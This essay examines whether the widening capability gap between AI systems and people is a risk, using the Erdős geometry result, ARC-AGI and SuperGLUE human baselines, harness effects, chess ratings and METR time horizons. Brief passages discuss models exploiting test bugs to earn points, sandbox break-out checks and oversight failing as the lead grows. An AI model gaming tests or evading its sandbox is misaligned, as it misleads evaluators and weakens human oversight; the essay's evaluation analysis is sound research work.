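# Whether the widening gap between human and AI capability is a source of risk

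## What the question asks

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now outperform the best humans at some tasks, and on several measures they are improving quickly while unaided human ability changes little. Researchers disagree about whether this widening gap is dangerous. A geometry result from May 2026 is one example of the gap.

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among $n$ points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Points in a row give $n-1$ such pairs, and a square grid gives about $2n$. A rescaled grid does slightly better, with $n^{1+C/\log\log n}$ pairs for some constant $C$, but the extra term in the exponent shrinks to zero as $n$ grows. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better. OpenAI (2026) announced on 20 May that one of its internal models had disproved this conjecture. For infinitely many values of $n$, the model's construction gives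 at least $n^{1+\delta}$ pairs for some fixed $\delta$ above zero. The Princeton mathematician Will Sawin has since shown that $\delta$ can be 0.014.

OpenAI had not built the model specifically for mathematics. The company was testing it on a collection of Erdős's problems, and researchers gave it this one "and walked away", according to Science News' *AI cracked an Erdős math problem. Now experts want guardrails* (2026). A group of outside mathematicians then checked the proof. By the start of August OpenAI had also published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which answered problems that had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade. By late November mathematicians had thousands of pages of AI-generated proofs to read, according to Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics* (2026).

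The geometry result harmed nobody and benefited mathematics, but an AI system succeeded where every person who had tried had failed. The question is whether a widening lead of that kind is a source of risk, a benefit, or only a sign of something else that we should worry about.

A *model* is a program whose behaviour comes from numbers that a developer has tuned on large amounts of data. It turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as a proof. An *agent* is a model set up to pursue a task over many steps with tools, for instance by running code and reading the results. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. *Alignment* is the match between the goals a system pursues and the goals that the people responsible for it intend; a system is *misaligned* when the two conflict. *Oversight* means people, or systems they trust, checking and correcting what an AI system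 does.

### Three blanks in every comparison

*Capability* is what a person, group or AI system can do under stated conditions, regardless of what it is inclined to do. A *capability gap* is the difference between an AI system and a named human reference on the same task and scale. AI progress narrows the gap until the two are equal, or at *parity*, and widens it after that. A gap in AI's favour can therefore widen only on tasks where AI systems have already overtaken the human reference.

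The claim that AI is ahead of humans is therefore incomplete unless we know which task is meant, which people AI is being compared with, and under which conditions. The geometry result shows how much the answer depends on these details.

The task was to find a counterexample to one conjecture by Erdős, which is much narrower than doing mathematics in general. Refuting the conjecture required techniques from algebraic number theory that specialists already knew well but nobody had applied to this problem, whereas proving it would probably have required new geometric ideas.

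Many excellent mathematicians had worked on the problem over eighty years. But Erdős believed his conjecture, and most of the human effort probably went into trying to prove it. Perhaps very few people had tried hard to refute it and also knew the relevant number theory. The model's lead over that small group is less certain than its lead over the wider group who spent any time on the problem.

Conditions include time, money, computing power, the number of attempts, outside help, and the *harness*, meaning the software, tools and memory around a model during a test. A single success from a collection of problems does not establish a success rate. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) made a similar complaint about the August results, noting that OpenAI claimed to have spent under 2,000 dollars on each solved problem but did not say how many problems had cost the same without being solved.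 The research organisation Epoch AI is more explicit in its benchmark *FrontierMath Erdős*, where every model attempts the same open problems in a fixed, published harness, within a budget and with no human guidance. Because the problems are open, a model cannot reproduce a complete solution from the literature. The benchmark allows a fair comparison between models, but a looser one with people, because it lacks a *human baseline*, the measured performance of a defined set of people on the same test. The only thing known about human performance on these problems is that no one has published a solution.

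The blank for people deserves the most care, because at least five different references go by the name "humans":

- **One person.** This could be a member of the public or an ordinary professional. Most adults could not follow the geometry proof, let alone find it, so a lead over them reveals little about the frontier of mathematics. It may reveal a lot about what a novice could do with the system's help.
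- **The best person.** In the geometry case this is whichever living mathematician was most likely to find the counterexample. A system that beats the best person can do something no employer could have hired an individual to do.
- **A team.** A specialist in discrete geometry and a specialist in number theory, working together, might have had all the knowledge that the refutation required. Beating each of them separately is not the same as beating the pair.
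- **People using AI.** This reference improves along with the technology. When Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, he had developed it with the company's model Claude, as International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported, so it is no clean instance of AI against people.
- **Humanity with its institutions.** Here the comparison is with universities, firms, courts and armies, and with everything people have written down. An AI system can outdo any scientist alive and remain far behind this reference.

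Even the geometry result is hard to place on the list, because the institutions of mathematics contributed to both sides of the comparison. The model's proof relies on theory that human mathematicians had built and preserved, and outside mathematicians then checked, explained and sharpened the argument.

The correct reference depends on the risk being considered. If the worry is that an amateur could build a weapon, the relevant measure is how much the system adds to the amateur's ability, and the system need not surpass any expert. If the worry is that a reviewer will approve flawed work, the reference is the reviewer with whatever tools they have. If the worry is that people might lose control of events altogether, the reference must be humanity with its institutions. A gap measured against one of these references does not apply to the others.

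### A risk source is not yet a risk

Even if the comparison is fully specified and the AI system is clearly ahead, it does not follow that anyone is in danger. A *risk source* is something that can give rise to harm, alone or with other conditions. *Risk* also includes how likely and how severe the harm would be. A tank of petrol is a risk source, and how much risk it poses depends on how well it is sealed, who lives nearby and whether anyone smokes near it.

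Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) apply this distinction to AI in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which draws on a workshop of 22 experts. They write that "model capabilities should be viewed as risk sources, not risks in themselves". They say risk arises from the interaction between what a model can do, what attackers choose to do with it, and how vulnerable the targets are. They also prefer to assess the whole AI system, including its tools and interfaces, rather than the model alone.

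Jackson and colleagues describe one family of cyberattack risk models in which AI can affect four factors: the number of attackers, the number of attacks each one launches, the chance of success at each step of an attack, and the damage a successful attack does. Multiplying the four gives a rough figure for expected harm.

Suppose an attack has five steps, each with a 50% chance of success once the attacker has completed the previous one. The whole attack then succeeds about 3% of the time. If an AI system raises the chance at every step to 80%, the attack succeeds about 33% of the time, so a seemingly moderate gain in skill makes success about ten times as likely. Now suppose defenders harden one of the five steps until only 1% of attempts get through it. The attack then succeeds about 0.4% of the time, less often than without the AI system, even though the attacker is much more capable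 at the other four steps. If the system also lets a hundred times as many people attempt the attack, the expected number of successes rises to more than ten times its original level.

Jackson and colleagues point out that most current risk models treat their parameters as independent, an assumption they consider rarely justified. For example, a system that is good at one step of an attack is likely to be good at the next.

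The distinction matters in practice because developers often tie their safety rules to *capability thresholds*, levels of tested ability at which a developer or government has said it will require stronger safeguards. Jackson and colleagues object that such tests can show that a capability exists without showing how likely or severe the resulting harm would be. They argue that a risk estimate that leaves out attackers and defences can be too low as well as too high. Their objection applies equally to people who infer danger from benchmark scores alone and to people who are reassured by a low score.

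The paper concentrates on catastrophic misuse, in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on part of the problem of losing control of AI systems. It sets aside questions such as the displacement of workers, which may cause harm without an attacker or a malfunction. It also deals with capability, whereas the question here concerns the gap between AI and people. A system less skilled than experts can still be dangerous if it helps people who are less skilled than it is, and a system can be far better than everyone at a board game without threatening anybody. Anyone who argues that the gap is a source of risk therefore has to explain what being ahead of people adds to the danger of being capable.

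### Three readings of the claim

"The widening gap is a source of risk" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one may not support the others.

It may mean that the gap is a **sign** of risk, so that when AI systems pull further ahead, risk is generally rising, whatever the cause. Grey and Segerie (2025) come close to this in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter on AI safety, when they ask why growing capabilities should concern anyone and answer that more capable systems create larger-scale risks. They include a chart of capability and risk rising together, but they label it as illustrative, so it isn't evidence for the claim.

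The gap could be a sign of risk without causing it, just as a falling barometer can signal a storm without causing it. Evidence for this reading would be a record showing that harm or near misses increase with the size of the gap. Raw incident counts are weak evidence of this. Grey and Segerie cite a database of more than 1,000 cases in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm, but such a count can grow simply because more people use AI or look for failures. Jackson and colleagues add that incidents are reported selectively, often without detail on which AI capabilities played a part. Comparing harm per use between weaker and stronger systems in similar settings would be much more informative. If harm per use fell for years while capability rose, the gap would be a poor indicator of risk.

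On another reading, the gap is an **ingredient** that raises risk when other conditions hold, chiefly misaligned goals, broad access or weak oversight. Most of the dangers that Grey and Segerie catalogue have this form. Misuse requires a person who wants to do harm, and misalignment requires a system with the wrong goals. The factors they call risk amplifiers, such as competition that leads firms to rush products to market or corporate indifference to known dangers, make every kind of harm more likely. Their third category, systemic risk, fits this form only loosely. Even if no single system behaves badly, harm can come from the way many people and firms come to depend on AI, or from the concentration of its benefits in few hands.

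Researchers can test this reading by holding capability fixed and changing a condition. They can run the same model with and without its safeguards, or under reviewers who understand the work and then under reviewers who do not. If risk drops sharply while the lead stays the same, the conditions accounted for much of the risk. They also have to change the size of the lead under constant conditions, to check whether the gap affects risk at all. For misuse, researchers can recruit volunteers and measure what the volunteers achieve with and without AI help. Jackson and colleagues expect such studies to become more important, because attackers will work AI into their operations in ways that are hard to see, and records of attacks without AI will become scarce.

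The strongest reading is that the gap is harmful or dangerous **by itself**. Harm and danger are separate claims, and the harm claim concerns what happens to people even when everything works. Grey and Segerie raise the possibility of "Ikigai risks", after the Japanese word for a person's purpose in life. People might be safe and comfortable but lose their sense of purpose because AI does every meaningful activity better. Grey and Segerie mention possible remedies, such as reserving some activities for people, but doubt whether purpose preserved in this way would satisfy anyone. Evidence for the harm claim would have to come from people whose skills AI has already surpassed, in places where nobody misused the system or lost an income to it, because poverty could otherwise explain their unhappiness just as well.

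The argument for danger is that a large enough AI lead over humans removes the conditions that were supposed to keep it harmless. I. J. Good, Stuart Russell and Richard Ngo have each developed a version of this argument. It depends on whether weak oversight is a separate condition or a consequence of the gap. If reviewers with good tools can still catch errors in work far beyond their own ability, then people can supply or neglect oversight, and the gap is only one contributor to the risk. But if reviewing fails whenever the lead passes a certain size, whatever tools the reviewers have, then the gap removes the other conditions and it is wrong to call it "only one condition among several". The relevant evidence is how often overseers succeed as the lead grows, and how much of any decline better methods can reverse.

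Each reading also supports a different response. Someone who sees the gap as a sign of risk should monitor it. Someone who sees it as one ingredient of risk, dangerous only in combination with other conditions, can either limit capability or fix those conditions, and will often find the conditions easier to fix. Only the claim that the gap is dangerous or harmful by itself gives a direct reason to keep it small.

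### The order of the questions

Judging any particular gap requires answering four questions in order, because each answer determines what the next question is about.

1. **Is the AI system ahead?** This requires a named task, named people and stated conditions. If the system is behind the relevant people, there is no lead to blame. The system may still be dangerous, for example by raising a novice to the level of an expert, but that is an argument about capability and access.

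2. **Is the lead growing?** A fast-improving system does not settle this, since people may be improving too, especially when they use AI themselves. A stable lead gives institutions time to adjust to it. A growing one can make safeguards obsolete that worked when someone last tested them.

3. **Does the lead give power, or defeat safeguards?** *Power* is the ability to change events in the world, and it takes access, resources and permission as well as capability. The model that refuted Erdős gained no control over anything by doing so. A comparable lead in breaking into computer networks would be another matter if the system had an internet connection. A lead can also do damage without conferring any power on the system, when the people who are meant to check its work no longer can.

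4. **Does the harm outweigh the benefit?** The same lead can produce both. OpenAI expects the abilities behind the geometry proof to be useful in biology, engineering and medicine, and in the same announcement says that the result adds to the urgency of understanding how to align very intelligent systems. Weighing the two requires estimates of likelihood and severity on each side, and a comparison with what people would have done without the system. It also requires attention to who gets the benefit and who bears the harm, since they may be different people, and to whether anyone could undo the harm afterwards.

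## How to compare an AI system fairly with people

A test can show whether an AI system outperforms people only if both take it under comparable conditions. Developers put a lot of work into testing the model, but the human scores often come from a small, cheap study that few readers look up. Language-processing researchers encountered this problem a few years ago, when models began to outscore people on reading tests.

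### How models became "superhuman" readers

SuperGLUE is a set of ten English-language tasks from 2019, each with a published human score. By 2023 the best systems beat people on six of the ten. Tedeschi, Bos and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, went back to see where the human scores had come from. (NLU stands for natural language understanding.)

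On most of the tests, the systems answered every question, while people answered only a sample. On a task about whether one sentence implies another, people saw 500 of 3,000 items. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, they saw only 100, or about 3%. People scored 89% on BoolQ and the best system scored 92.4%. But with 100 questions, luck can easily move a score of 89% by six points in either direction, so the result doesn't establish that the system was ahead.

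Some of the people also had little reason to try hard. One research team paid about 3.60 dollars an hour. Another didn't report what it paid, and its annotators got 18% of a set of two-way judgements wrong.

Some of the answers counted as human errors were correct, because the official answers were wrong. The official answer to one question, whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel, is yes, although the passage explains that shower gel is a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo. In another item, about what affects the motion of an object, "Mass of the object" is marked correct and "The object's mass" is marked wrong. A careful reader loses marks on items like these, while a system trained on thousands of similar items can learn the habits of the people who wrote them. On several datasets that test whether one sentence implies another, models did surprisingly well without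 seeing the first sentence, because the crowdworkers who wrote the contradictions had relied heavily on negating words.

Tedeschi and colleagues concluded that there was no real evidence for superhuman performance, and none for the opposite claim either. Critics of benchmarks tend to forget the second point. A bad comparison doesn't show whether the AI system or people perform better.

One part of their critique is out of date. The systems that beat people in 2023 were specialists, tuned on training data for each task. ChatGPT, which wasn't tuned this way, scored 58% on one SuperGLUE task where people scored 100%. Current models are generalists and much stronger. The faults in how human performance is measured have lasted longer. In *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) reviewed research on measurement and AI evaluation to produce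 a checklist for designing, running and reporting human baselines. They applied it to 115 existing baselines and concluded that the usual methods lack the rigour and documentation to support the claims of "super-human" performance often based on them.

### Six decisions, in order

A tester who wants a fair comparison has to make six decisions, and it helps to make them before seeing any scores.

1. Choose the task and say what it stands for. Hardly anyone cares how a model does on one particular set of mathematics questions; they care whether it can do mathematics. Psychologists use the term *construct validity* for whether a test measures what its users think it measures, and Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, applies the idea to AI benchmarks. Kearns cites studies in which changing the names in an arithmetic problem, or paraphrasing a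 question, drastically shifted models' scores. That would be odd if the scores measured only arithmetic. A simple safeguard is to write down the claim that the score will support, and which result would count against it.

2. Choose people who fit the claim. A claim about replacing accountants needs accountants, and a claim about the public needs something like a sample of the public. Screening matters as much as recruitment. On six of the SuperGLUE tasks, only workers who scored at or above the median in a training round went on to the main test, so "human performance" there meant the better half of a pool of crowdworkers.

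3. Give both sides the same instructions, time and tools, and give the people a reason to try. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes one of the better attempts. The ARC Prize Foundation, which builds tests of how well AI systems handle unfamiliar problems, brought 458 members of the public to a testing centre in San Francisco. They got the same written prompt as the models, nobody mentioned AI testing to them, and each person had one try at each game. They earned about 130 dollars for 90 minutes, plus 5 dollars for every game they solved. A supervised room has another advantage over an online study: nobody can quietly ask a chatbot, which would turn the exercise into a test of people working with AI. Conditions never match exactly, so the tester should list the differences that remain and say which side they favour.

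4. Fix the AI side. This means the exact version of the model, whether its safeguards were on, the harness, the number of attempts and the budget. If safeguards make a model refuse, it can look incapable when it is only unwilling. Attempts matter because they add up quickly: a model with a 50% chance on each try will solve a problem at least once in five tries about 97% of the time. If the people had one try, so should the model.

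5. Score blind. A program can mark answers that are simply right or wrong. Essays, designs and diagnoses need judges who don't know whether a person or a machine produced them, and there should be more than one judge, because judges disagree. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026) reviews how researchers use human judges for long machine-written texts, based on papers at computational linguistics conferences from 2023 to 2025. Only 9% of the papers reported statistical metrics, and none calculated in advance how large a sample they needed. Of the papers that used several judges, about half reported how far the judges agreed.

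6. Report uncertainty for people as well as for the model. It depends on the number of people and not only on the number of questions. Tedeschi and colleagues also ask researchers to publish each person's answers, and for this purpose that may be the most useful habit of all. An average of 60% could mean that everybody scored 60%, or that six people in ten scored 100% and the rest scored nothing. A model that scores 90% beats everyone in one case and loses to most people in the other.

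Readers can only check these decisions if the developer reports them. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out a standard for reporting tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, after consulting 23 experts. For human baselines, they ask developers to describe the sample, how they recruited it, how the human test differed from the AI test, and how they got people to perform at their best. A developer with no human baseline should explain why and offer another point of comparison. The standard covers only reporting, so a developer could follow it fully and still run a poor test. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports from spring 2025 with the standard and found noticeable departures.

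### Ahead of the average person, behind the panel

The ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025 as a test meant to be easy for people and hard for AI systems. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which an unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The test-taker must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. People and models both get two attempts.

At the launch, ARC Prize (2025) published two human scores. The average test-taker scored 60%, while a panel scored 100%, with a task counted as solved if at least two people had solved it. In July 2026, OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5%. The model therefore scored far above the average test-taker and slightly below the panel, and either comparison would be accurate to report.

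*ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports human data from 407 people, who worked alone on tasks in random order during 90-minute sessions in a conference room. They received $115 to $150, plus $5 per solved task. They made 13,405 attempts at 1,848 test grids, or about 33 per person, so a typical participant saw only a small part of the material.

The foundation then kept a task in the test only if at least two people had solved one or more of its grids, so the panel's 100% is a result of how the tasks were chosen. The panel would still have scored 100% if the foundation had written much harder puzzles and thrown out every one that fewer than two people solved.

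The panel was also generous in size. About nine or ten people tried each task, according to ARC Prize. Suppose ten people work independently and each has a 60% chance of solving a given task. The chance that at least two of them succeed is

$$1 - 0.4^{10} - 10 \times 0.6 \times 0.4^{9} \approx 99.8\%.$$

Even if each of the ten people had only a 30% chance of answering correctly, at least two would succeed about 85% of the time. The panel also didn't have to know which of its ten answers was right, whereas a real team would have to agree on one. A tester could score the model the same way by running it ten times and giving credit whenever at least two runs were correct. Its score would probably rise above 92.5%.

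The panel is still the right reference for the foundation's main question, which is whether there are tasks that people can do and AI systems can't. For that question, it is enough that somebody solved each task. *H-ARC* (2024) makes a similar case about the earlier test, ARC-AGI-1. Ten people recruited online tried each task, with three attempts apiece, and for 98.8% of the tasks at least one of them succeeded. This is good evidence that people can do the tasks, but it is little evidence of how well a given person would do.

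The 60% average has problems of its own, and most of them make people look worse than they are. Chollet and colleagues counted any look at a puzzle that lasted over five seconds as an attempt, so someone who glanced at a hard one and moved on had failed it. With 90 minutes on the clock and 5 dollars for each success, moving on was often the sensible thing to do. The average also depends on what one counts:

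| Human reference on ARC-AGI-2 | Human score | GPT-5.6 Sol's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Average test-taker, as published at launch | 60% | 32.5 |
| All attempts, including tasks later dropped | 62% | 30.5 |
| Average over test grids after selection | 66% | 26.5 |
| Average over tasks after selection | 75% | 17.5 |
| At least two people per task | 100% | −7.5 |

GPT-5.6 Sol leads on every version of the human average, but the table doesn't include a strong individual who took the whole test. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people who took all of ARC-AGI-1's private tasks scored 97% and 98%, and that between them they solved every task. If people like that did equally well on ARC-AGI-2, they would still be ahead of the model, but this is a guess because ARC-AGI-2 is harder for people too. A fair conclusion is that the model has passed the ordinary member of the public, but how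 it compares with the best person is unknown, and the panel's 100% can't settle that.

### One model, two scores

The foundation's next test, ARC-AGI-3, shows the same problem on the AI side of the comparison. It consists of small turn-based games in which players aren't told the rules or the goal. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), humans could solve 100% of the games when the test was released in March, while the best AI model scored 0.50%.

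Those two numbers measure different things. The human figure means at least two people finished each game, while the AI figure is a score for efficiency. If the human baseline for a level is $h$ actions and the AI system needs $a$ actions, the system earns $(h/a)^2$, with a cap on the credit for beating the baseline. A system that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. A system that finished every level of every game but used 40% more actions than the baseline would score about 51%.

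People also score below 100% on average. The foundation's records for the 25 public games list 342 plays, and the player finished the game in 145 of them (about 42%). OpenAI used the same records to estimate that the average tester would score 48% on the efficiency measure.

The forum commenter momom2 called the contrast between 100% and under 1% "basically p-hacking", meaning that the designers chose the analysis to get a striking result. The complaint is fair about the pairing of the two numbers, but the models of March 2026 would also have looked very weak next to a human average of 48%.

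In September 2026 ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games, which developers cannot see in advance. It used two harnesses. The Standard harness is a minimal interface, the same for every company's models, and the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's own features, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condense long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives both sets of scores for six levels of reasoning effort, of which these are four:

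| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did far better in the Provider Adapter with reasoning effort set to none than in the Standard harness at maximum effort, so the software around the model affected its performance more than reasoning effort did.

The likely reason is memory. Two months earlier, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explained why GPT-5.6 Sol had done so badly at the games. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old history instead of deleting it, the model's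 score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in a harness that raises its own models' scores, but ARC Prize ran the later comparison itself and found an even larger difference in points.

Which harness is fair depends on the comparison. ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness to rank different companies' models on equal terms, and argues that a truly general system should be able to cope with it. The Provider Adapter seems fairer for comparing models with people, because the testers in San Francisco could remember their thinking from one move to the next. But they had no scratch pad and couldn't run code. ARC Prize also tested Astra in a third harness with a code sandbox, where Astra wrote its own maze solvers and search programs. ARC Prize rightly treats that result as the joint performance of a model and its tools.

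A harness can also contain human knowledge of the test. Before the launch, ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games, then tried them on the others. On a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% alone and 97.1% with one of these harnesses. On another game, it scored 0.0% both ways. The 97.1% was probably due mostly to the people who built the harness.

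The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among players who completed it, which leaves out everyone who got stuck. ARC Prize originally used the second-best player, but found that one lucky run could set the baseline. In the Provider Adapter, at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels, so it has passed the typical successful member of the public, a higher bar than the average person. In the Standard harness, where it scored 62.7%, it falls short of that group. It is probably still ahead of the average tester there, because OpenAI's estimate of 48% for the average tester comes from the public games, which are easier than the ones Astra played.

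People cost far less than Astra. Astra's run in the Standard harness cost $26,098 for 55 games, or about $475 per game. ARC Prize paid people roughly $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each game they finished.

### Leaked questions, faulty tests and cheating

A test score means little if the model has already seen the questions. Developers train models on enormous amounts of web text, which often includes test items. Tedeschi and colleagues cite a system called BART, whose accuracy on a set of factual questions fell from 76% to below 2% when neither the question nor the answer had appeared in its training data.

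Leaks can also be indirect. ARC-AGI tasks reach a model as arrays of numbers, each standing for a colour. When ARC Prize tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt didn't mention ARC-AGI or explain which number meant which colour. The model's reasoning still used the correct colours, which strongly suggests that its training data included plenty of ARC-AGI material. This may have happened without the private tasks leaking, since a developer can have a model invent and solve millions of similar puzzles, then train on the solutions that check out. ARC Prize believes that something like this happened with both of its earlier tests, whether or not anyone intended it.

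Differences in practice affect what GPT-5.6 Sol's 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 can show. The people in the conference room had never practised on such puzzles, while recent models may have had a great deal of practice. The score can still support the claim that the model can solve ARC-AGI-2 tasks, but practice could account for much of its lead if the claim is that it handles unfamiliar problems better than people do. ARC Prize responded by releasing only 25 of the 135 games in ARC-AGI-3 and deliberately making the private games different from the public ones.

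Wrong answer keys can distort a comparison in either direction. If 10% of the official answers are wrong, a flawless solver scores 90%. A system that scores 95% on such a test has presumably learned some of the mistakes, and a person who scores 88% may be nearly perfect. Testers can look for errors in the key by having independent experts work through the items on which good solvers disagree with it. Tests for AI agents also need other checks. For example, ARC Prize runs random players through its games and accepts a level only if random play solves it less than once in 10,000 tries.

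Cheating means earning the points without doing the task. Suppose a level takes people 20 actions and a model finds a bug that lets it finish in 2. Without the cap on ARC-AGI-3 scores, that bug could outweigh honest play on the rest of the game. The more tools a model has, the more ways it has to cheat, so testers have to read the records of its runs as well as the totals. ARC Prize said it saw no evidence of Astra trying to break out of the code sandbox. Testers should also decide beforehand whether an exploit counts as a success or a failure. This choice affects both benchmark scores and time horizons (the length of task a model can complete with a given probability).

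### Signs of a bad comparison

Most readers will never see the raw data behind a claim that AI has overtaken people. Some warning signs are visible without it.

- Nobody can say who the humans were. "Above human average" is empty until someone names the group. Descriptions also decay as they travel: The Decoder reported that "a panel of 10 experts" had scored 100% on ARC-AGI-2, when the test-takers were members of the public, different ones for each task.

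- The two scores come from different set-ups. After Astra's launch, many outlets set its 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's score came from the Provider Adapter and Sol's from the Standard harness, as TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out, admitting that its own coverage had made the mistake. The like-for-like figures are 62.7% and 7.8%, still an enormous jump.

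- One side gets its best result and the other its typical one. The top score from many runs of a model belongs next to the top human score. The same goes for a model's average and a panel that needs only two successes out of ten.

- Basic numbers are missing. A reader should be able to find how many questions there were, how many people answered them and how many times the model ran. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two Stanford researchers whom TNW quotes, looked up OpenAI's internal test of how often Astra makes things up and found that the documentation didn't even state the number of test items.

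- The numbers change after publication. Fortune compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch post for Astra and found that five figures had moved, TNW reports. One error rate went from 4.2% to 2% and back again. Results do shift in the last hours before a launch for innocent reasons, but the developer should say what changed. Reuel and Hardy use the word "benchmaxxing" for the less innocent version, in which a company reruns a test under different conditions until the number improves.

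- The claim is much broader than the test. According to TNW, OpenAI used the 99.9% to declare the arrival of artificial general intelligence, or AGI. ARC Prize, which ran the test, declined to call Astra AGI, because its games have fixed rules and definite goals and the real world mostly doesn't.

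## How to measure whether the gap is widening

Whether the gap is widening depends partly on whether we measure it as a difference or a ratio. Suppose human proofreaders miss 10 in every 100 errors and an AI system misses 1. A few years later, better-trained proofreaders miss 2 and a newer system misses 0.1. The difference has shrunk from 9 percentage points to 1.9, but the proofreaders now miss 20 times as many errors as the system, up from 10 times.

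The difference and the ratio can move in opposite directions only if human performance changes. A publisher who wants fewer misprints cares about the difference, but the ratio of error rates matters more in long chains of work where a single mistake ruins everything. Someone who gets each step right 98% of the time completes 100 steps without a mistake 13% of the time. At 99.9% per step, that rises to 90%.

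The proofreading scores also have a ceiling. If people catch 98 errors in 100, no system can lead them by more than 2 points. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, point out that benchmarks have a floor too, since a bad model and an extremely bad one both score 0%. A benchmark can separate models only while they score in the middle of its range, and they pass through the middle quickly. A chart of such scores will show AI catching up with people and then levelling off just above them, even if the underlying progress never slowed.

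Better AI narrows the gap until AI reaches human level and widens it after that, so a steep line on a chart of AI progress doesn't show whether the gap is widening unless the chart also marks human level.

Most test scores also have unequal steps. Going from 40% to 50% may take a small improvement and going from 80% to 90% a much larger one, or the reverse. Such a test can rank two systems but can't show how much better one is. To measure how fast a gap is growing, we need a scale that has no ceiling and whose steps mean the same thing everywhere. Chess has had something close to this for decades.

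### Chess ratings

The physicist Arpad Elo devised the rating system that chess federations use. A win counts as 1 point and a draw as half a point, and a player's expected score in a game is

$$E = \frac{1}{1+10^{(R_{\text{opponent}}-R_{\text{own}})/400}}$$

where $R$ stands for a rating. Two equal players each expect 0.5. A player who is 400 points behind expects 1/11, or about 9%, and one who is 800 points behind expects 1/101, or about 1%. After each game, a player's rating moves up or down in proportion to how far the result departed from the expected score. Anyone who keeps beating expectations keeps rising, so the scale has no top.

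The formula can also convert a match result into an implied difference in rating. In May 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3.5 points to 2.5, which implies a lead of about 60 rating points. In 2006 the program Deep Fritz beat the champion Vladimir Kramnik by 4 to 2, which implies a lead of about 120. Today the strongest engine, Stockfish, has a rating of roughly 3,650 on a widely used list, and the best human players are a little above 2,800.

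| Year | Human | Machine | Machine's lead | Human's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Kasparov, about 2,800 | Deep Blue | about 60 (from the match) | 42% |
| 2006 | Kramnik, about 2,750 | Deep Fritz | about 120 (from the match) | 33% |
| Today | Best player, about 2,840 | Stockfish, about 3,650 | about 800 (from rating lists) | about 1% (expected) |

The early estimates of computers' lead in chess are very uncertain, because each comes from only six games. In 2005 the computer Hydra beat Michael Adams, one of the ten best players in the world, by 5.5 to 0.5. Taken literally, that score implies a lead of more than 400 Elo points, but Deep Fritz's win over Kramnik a year later implies a lead of only 120.

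The lead of 800 points has a different problem, which is that people and engines are rated separately, each from games against their own kind. The formula uses only differences between ratings, so adding 500 points to every engine's rating would not change any prediction about games between engines. Only games between people and engines can put the two lists on the same scale, and few serious ones have been played since 2006. The true lead could easily be 700 or 900, which would make the human's expected score about 1.7% or 0.6%.

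The widening gap between chess engines and humans is well established. The newest engines rate far above older ones on the same lists, while the highest human rating ever, Magnus Carlsen's 2,882 in 2014, is less than 100 points above Kasparov's in 1997. The gap is still growing when measured by rating, but it has almost stopped growing when measured by the human's expected score, because another 200 rating points would only lower that score from 1% to 0.3%.

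### METR's time horizon

Most work isn't a game between two players, so nobody can rate an AI system against a programmer by having them play each other. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, measures time horizons instead, and takes the length of a task to be the time that skilled people need for it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method it used until this autumn:

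1. METR collects over a hundred self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a program can mark as passed or failed.

2. It pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do most of the tasks as quickly as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times. Where METR lacks reliable times, it uses expert estimates or times from its own quality checks.

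3. It gives each model a harness with tools and runs it six times on every task.

4. It fits a curve to the results. If $t$ is the length of a task, the model's chance of success is

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^k}$$

where $h$ and $k$ are the numbers that fit the model's results best. This is a logistic curve in the logarithm of task length. It has the same shape as Elo's formula, with the task as the opponent and the logarithm of its length as the opponent's rating.

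5. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the 50% horizon, and this equals $h$. The 80% horizon is always shorter.

6. METR repeats this for many models and plots their horizons on a logarithmic scale against their release dates. If the points lie near a straight line, the horizon is growing exponentially, and the slope gives the time it takes to double.

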